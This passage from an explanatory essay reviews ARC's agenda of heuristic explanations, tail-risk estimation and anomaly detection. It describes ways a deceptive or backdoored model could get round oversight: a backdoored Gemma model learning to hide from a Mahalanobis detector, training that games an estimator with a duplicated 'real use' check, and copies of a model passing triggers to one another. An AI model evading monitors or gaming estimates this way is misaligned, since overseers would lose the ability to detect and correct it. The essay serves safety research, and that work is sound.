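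Developers could also use it to check the advance estimate. If $G$ can't predict its own errors, and Christiano and colleagues think it shouldn't be able to, then its estimates for individual inputs from $D$ should average to its estimate for $D$ as a whole. Suppose the advance estimate is $10^{-7}$, but the estimates for the first thousand real requests average $10^{-5}$. Either real requests don't resemble $D$ or $\Pi$ leaves something out. Developers would very probably learn this before any catastrophe occurred, since a thousand requests at that rate would cause only 0.01 catastrophes on average.

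The same estimator could handle safe distillation, in which a fast, untrusted model $U$ learns to imitate a slow, trusted model $T$. Developers would look for arguments that make

$$G\big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\lVert U(x) - T(x) \rVert^2\big] \mid \Pi\big)$$

low, which means that they explain why the two models give similar outputs. For a new input, $G$ would use these arguments and the trace of $U$ to estimate $T(x^*)$. If the reason for the agreement didn't extend to the new input, the estimate could differ from $U$'s actual output.

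### What happens if nobody finds the explanations?

All of these uses depend on finding $\Pi$, which Christiano and colleagues call one of the most important and difficult questions for anomaly detection. For estimation, they don't yet have a measure of explanation quality for the search to optimize.

ARC's two methods are therefore not independent safeguards. If each needed its own breakthrough, with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one working method would be 19%. If both need the same breakthrough, that chance is at most 10%.

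A bad explanation could also make both methods fail at once. Suppose an explanation included the model's good behavior as a basic fact. The estimated probability of catastrophe would be low, and the anomaly detector would have no basis for flagging any output that looked good. Christiano argues that a good search for explanations would avoid this because it selects for simple facts. That "Obama" usually follows "Barack" is a simple fact about the world, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself.

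Matolcsi's biggest fear about ARC's plan is that this search could use up its budget before reaching the parts that matter for deception. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. If the search gets credit for deriving both from gravity, it could use that budget on physics the model never learned.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs to decide which details to explain. For a model with a trillion parameters, he hopes for a single explanation of about the same size that would help answer typical questions about the model. The estimator would handle unimportant details by using more computation. Such an explanation would give both methods a common foundation, but nobody has built one for a trained network.

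The shared risk applies only to ARC's versions, which rely on heuristic explanations. Importance sampling instead needs a way to search for failures, and a Mahalanobis detector needs a trusted set. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* works without information about how the model was trained, whereas ARC expects to have to watch the training. An operator could combine methods like these to avoid relying on heuristic explanations, although they can still share other weaknesses, such as the Gaussian assumption above.

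### Training against an estimate

Ordinary training can't correct a failure that never appears in the training data. If a failure occurs on 1 input in 10 million, it has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a million examples. An estimate of the failure's probability could still provide a training signal at every step.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a version of this for Gaussian inputs. The red team chooses the mean and covariance that give the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, and the developers train $M$ to lower that estimate, so neither has to find a specific input on which $M$ fails.

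Wu and colleagues tested whether one can train a network on an estimate. They used cumulant propagation to train a small network to imitate a random one with twice its width, without running either on sampled inputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation per step. They suggest this is because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and a network becomes less random as it learns. The experiment didn't involve a rare failure, so it doesn't show that such training would make a model safer.

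Training might lower the estimate without making failures rarer. Suppose an estimator treats a model's internal checks as independent, and the model acts catastrophically when a single check for whether it is in real use passes, which happens on 1 input in 10 million. If training replaced this check with three copies that must all pass, the model would behave exactly as before. But the estimate would fall from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-21}$, so training would strongly favor the change.

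ARC's answer is to build an estimator that training can't defeat. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer describes the aim as breaking a model into pieces that can't combine to produce deception. Analyzing one neuron at a time wouldn't be enough, because neurons that can't be deceptively aligned individually can still produce deception together. Each piece must therefore be simple and independent of the others. The three copied checks are simple but not independent, so a good estimator would have to detect that they are the same.

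Matolcsi thinks training against estimates is promising and that researchers could usefully test it with much simpler tools than ARC's. The estimates wouldn't have to be accurate probabilities, as long as lowering them made the model safer. However, some failures would be too improbable under $D$ to affect training. If a model fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, even a perfect estimate would be so close to zero that other changes in the training signal would outweigh it.

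### Training against an anomaly detector

Developers could also penalize a model whenever it gets a good result for an unusual reason. If the detector were reliable, this would discourage reward hacking. But the model could learn to keep its unusual reasons from showing up in the detector's measurements.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, a backdoored Gemma model learned to do this against a Mahalanobis detector but not against the influence-based one. The researchers were imitating an attacker, but well-meaning developers who applied the same penalty would create the same incentive. They should at least check the result with a different kind of detector that was not used in training.

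A milder option, proposed by Johnston and colleagues, is to have the detector flag anomalous training signals so that developers can investigate or discard them. The model isn't penalized for being flagged, so training doesn't directly teach it to evade the detector, but there is still some pressure in that direction. Suppose 1% of the highly rated outputs fooled the grader, and the detector removes nine-tenths of those. Training will still reward the remaining 0.1%, which are the ones the detector can't recognize.

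Training the model to lower $q$ would reward it for avoiding catastrophes or for making them easier for $A$ to flag. Either would be an improvement, whereas penalizing anomaly scores rewards a model for making anomalies harder to detect. The model could also lower $q$ by causing $A$ to flag everything, so developers would have to limit the false alarm rate. They would still need a robust estimator, and nobody seems to have tried training a model this way.

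### ARC's priorities in 2026

ARC has put most of its effort into estimation. *Competing with sampling* describes how ARC reorganized its research in 2025 around outperforming random sampling, a goal it considered more concrete than its earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications. In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform for AI contests, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which invites people to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs. The contest uses eight-layer networks of width 256, about as deep as those on which ARC's most detailed method did worse than sampling.

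Winer's account of the full plan has four steps:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as it forms in the model.
2. Turn this structure into advice for an estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the input distribution to estimate the probability of catastrophe.
4. Train the model to lower the estimate.

Anomaly detection is an optional addition, and is mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining why models perform well at all.

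The plan also needs a precise definition of good behavior, which Winer calls the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. One difficulty is distinguishing an action that makes the world better from one that only makes the user think so. ARC hoped to help with much the same problem when it proposed using anomaly detection to repair $C$. That work is on hold, so the final step could produce a model that is very good at satisfying a flawed $C$.

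Christiano supports the same order of work. He still expects explanations to help define training goals in terms of the causes of what people observe, but says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because finding explanations is probably the main bottleneck. When he announced his return as executive director, he gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically and using them to answer questions that sampling can't.

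He thinks there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work as a backup. He estimates that the next few years of this work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

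An outside mathematician who reviewed the agenda in 2026 found the work on estimators solid but doubted it could provide a guarantee for an advanced system within the few years that may be left. The reviewer also challenged Winer's argument that ARC can safely learn about inputs from samples because nobody has optimized the world's data to fool people. Users paste AI-written text into prompts, models retrieve AI-written web pages, and agents send each other messages. Sampling would still measure how common AI-written inputs are, but a deceptive model that can write text other copies of it will read could supply their trigger after the developers finish sampling.

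The reviewer added that an efficient estimator would speed up AI development as well as make it safer. The speedup could become a concern, but so far training on ARC's estimates is slower than ordinary training.

Matolcsi would have reversed ARC's priorities, at least for practical results. He doubted that estimation as ARC pursued it would become useful, but hoped that work on anomaly detection might add some interesting techniques to a larger collection of safety methods, even if it never solved the hardest cases. *MAD Agenda*, a proposal from outside ARC, is also more optimistic about anomaly detection. It calls the problem important and possibly tractable, and aims to supply the concrete mathematical conjectures that Winer says the method lacks.

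Events since Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 partly support both views. ARC's clearest mathematical success has been in estimation, though only for random networks. Anomaly detection tools now run on real language models, as Matolcsi hoped, but other groups built them, and the tools don't use ARC's explanations.
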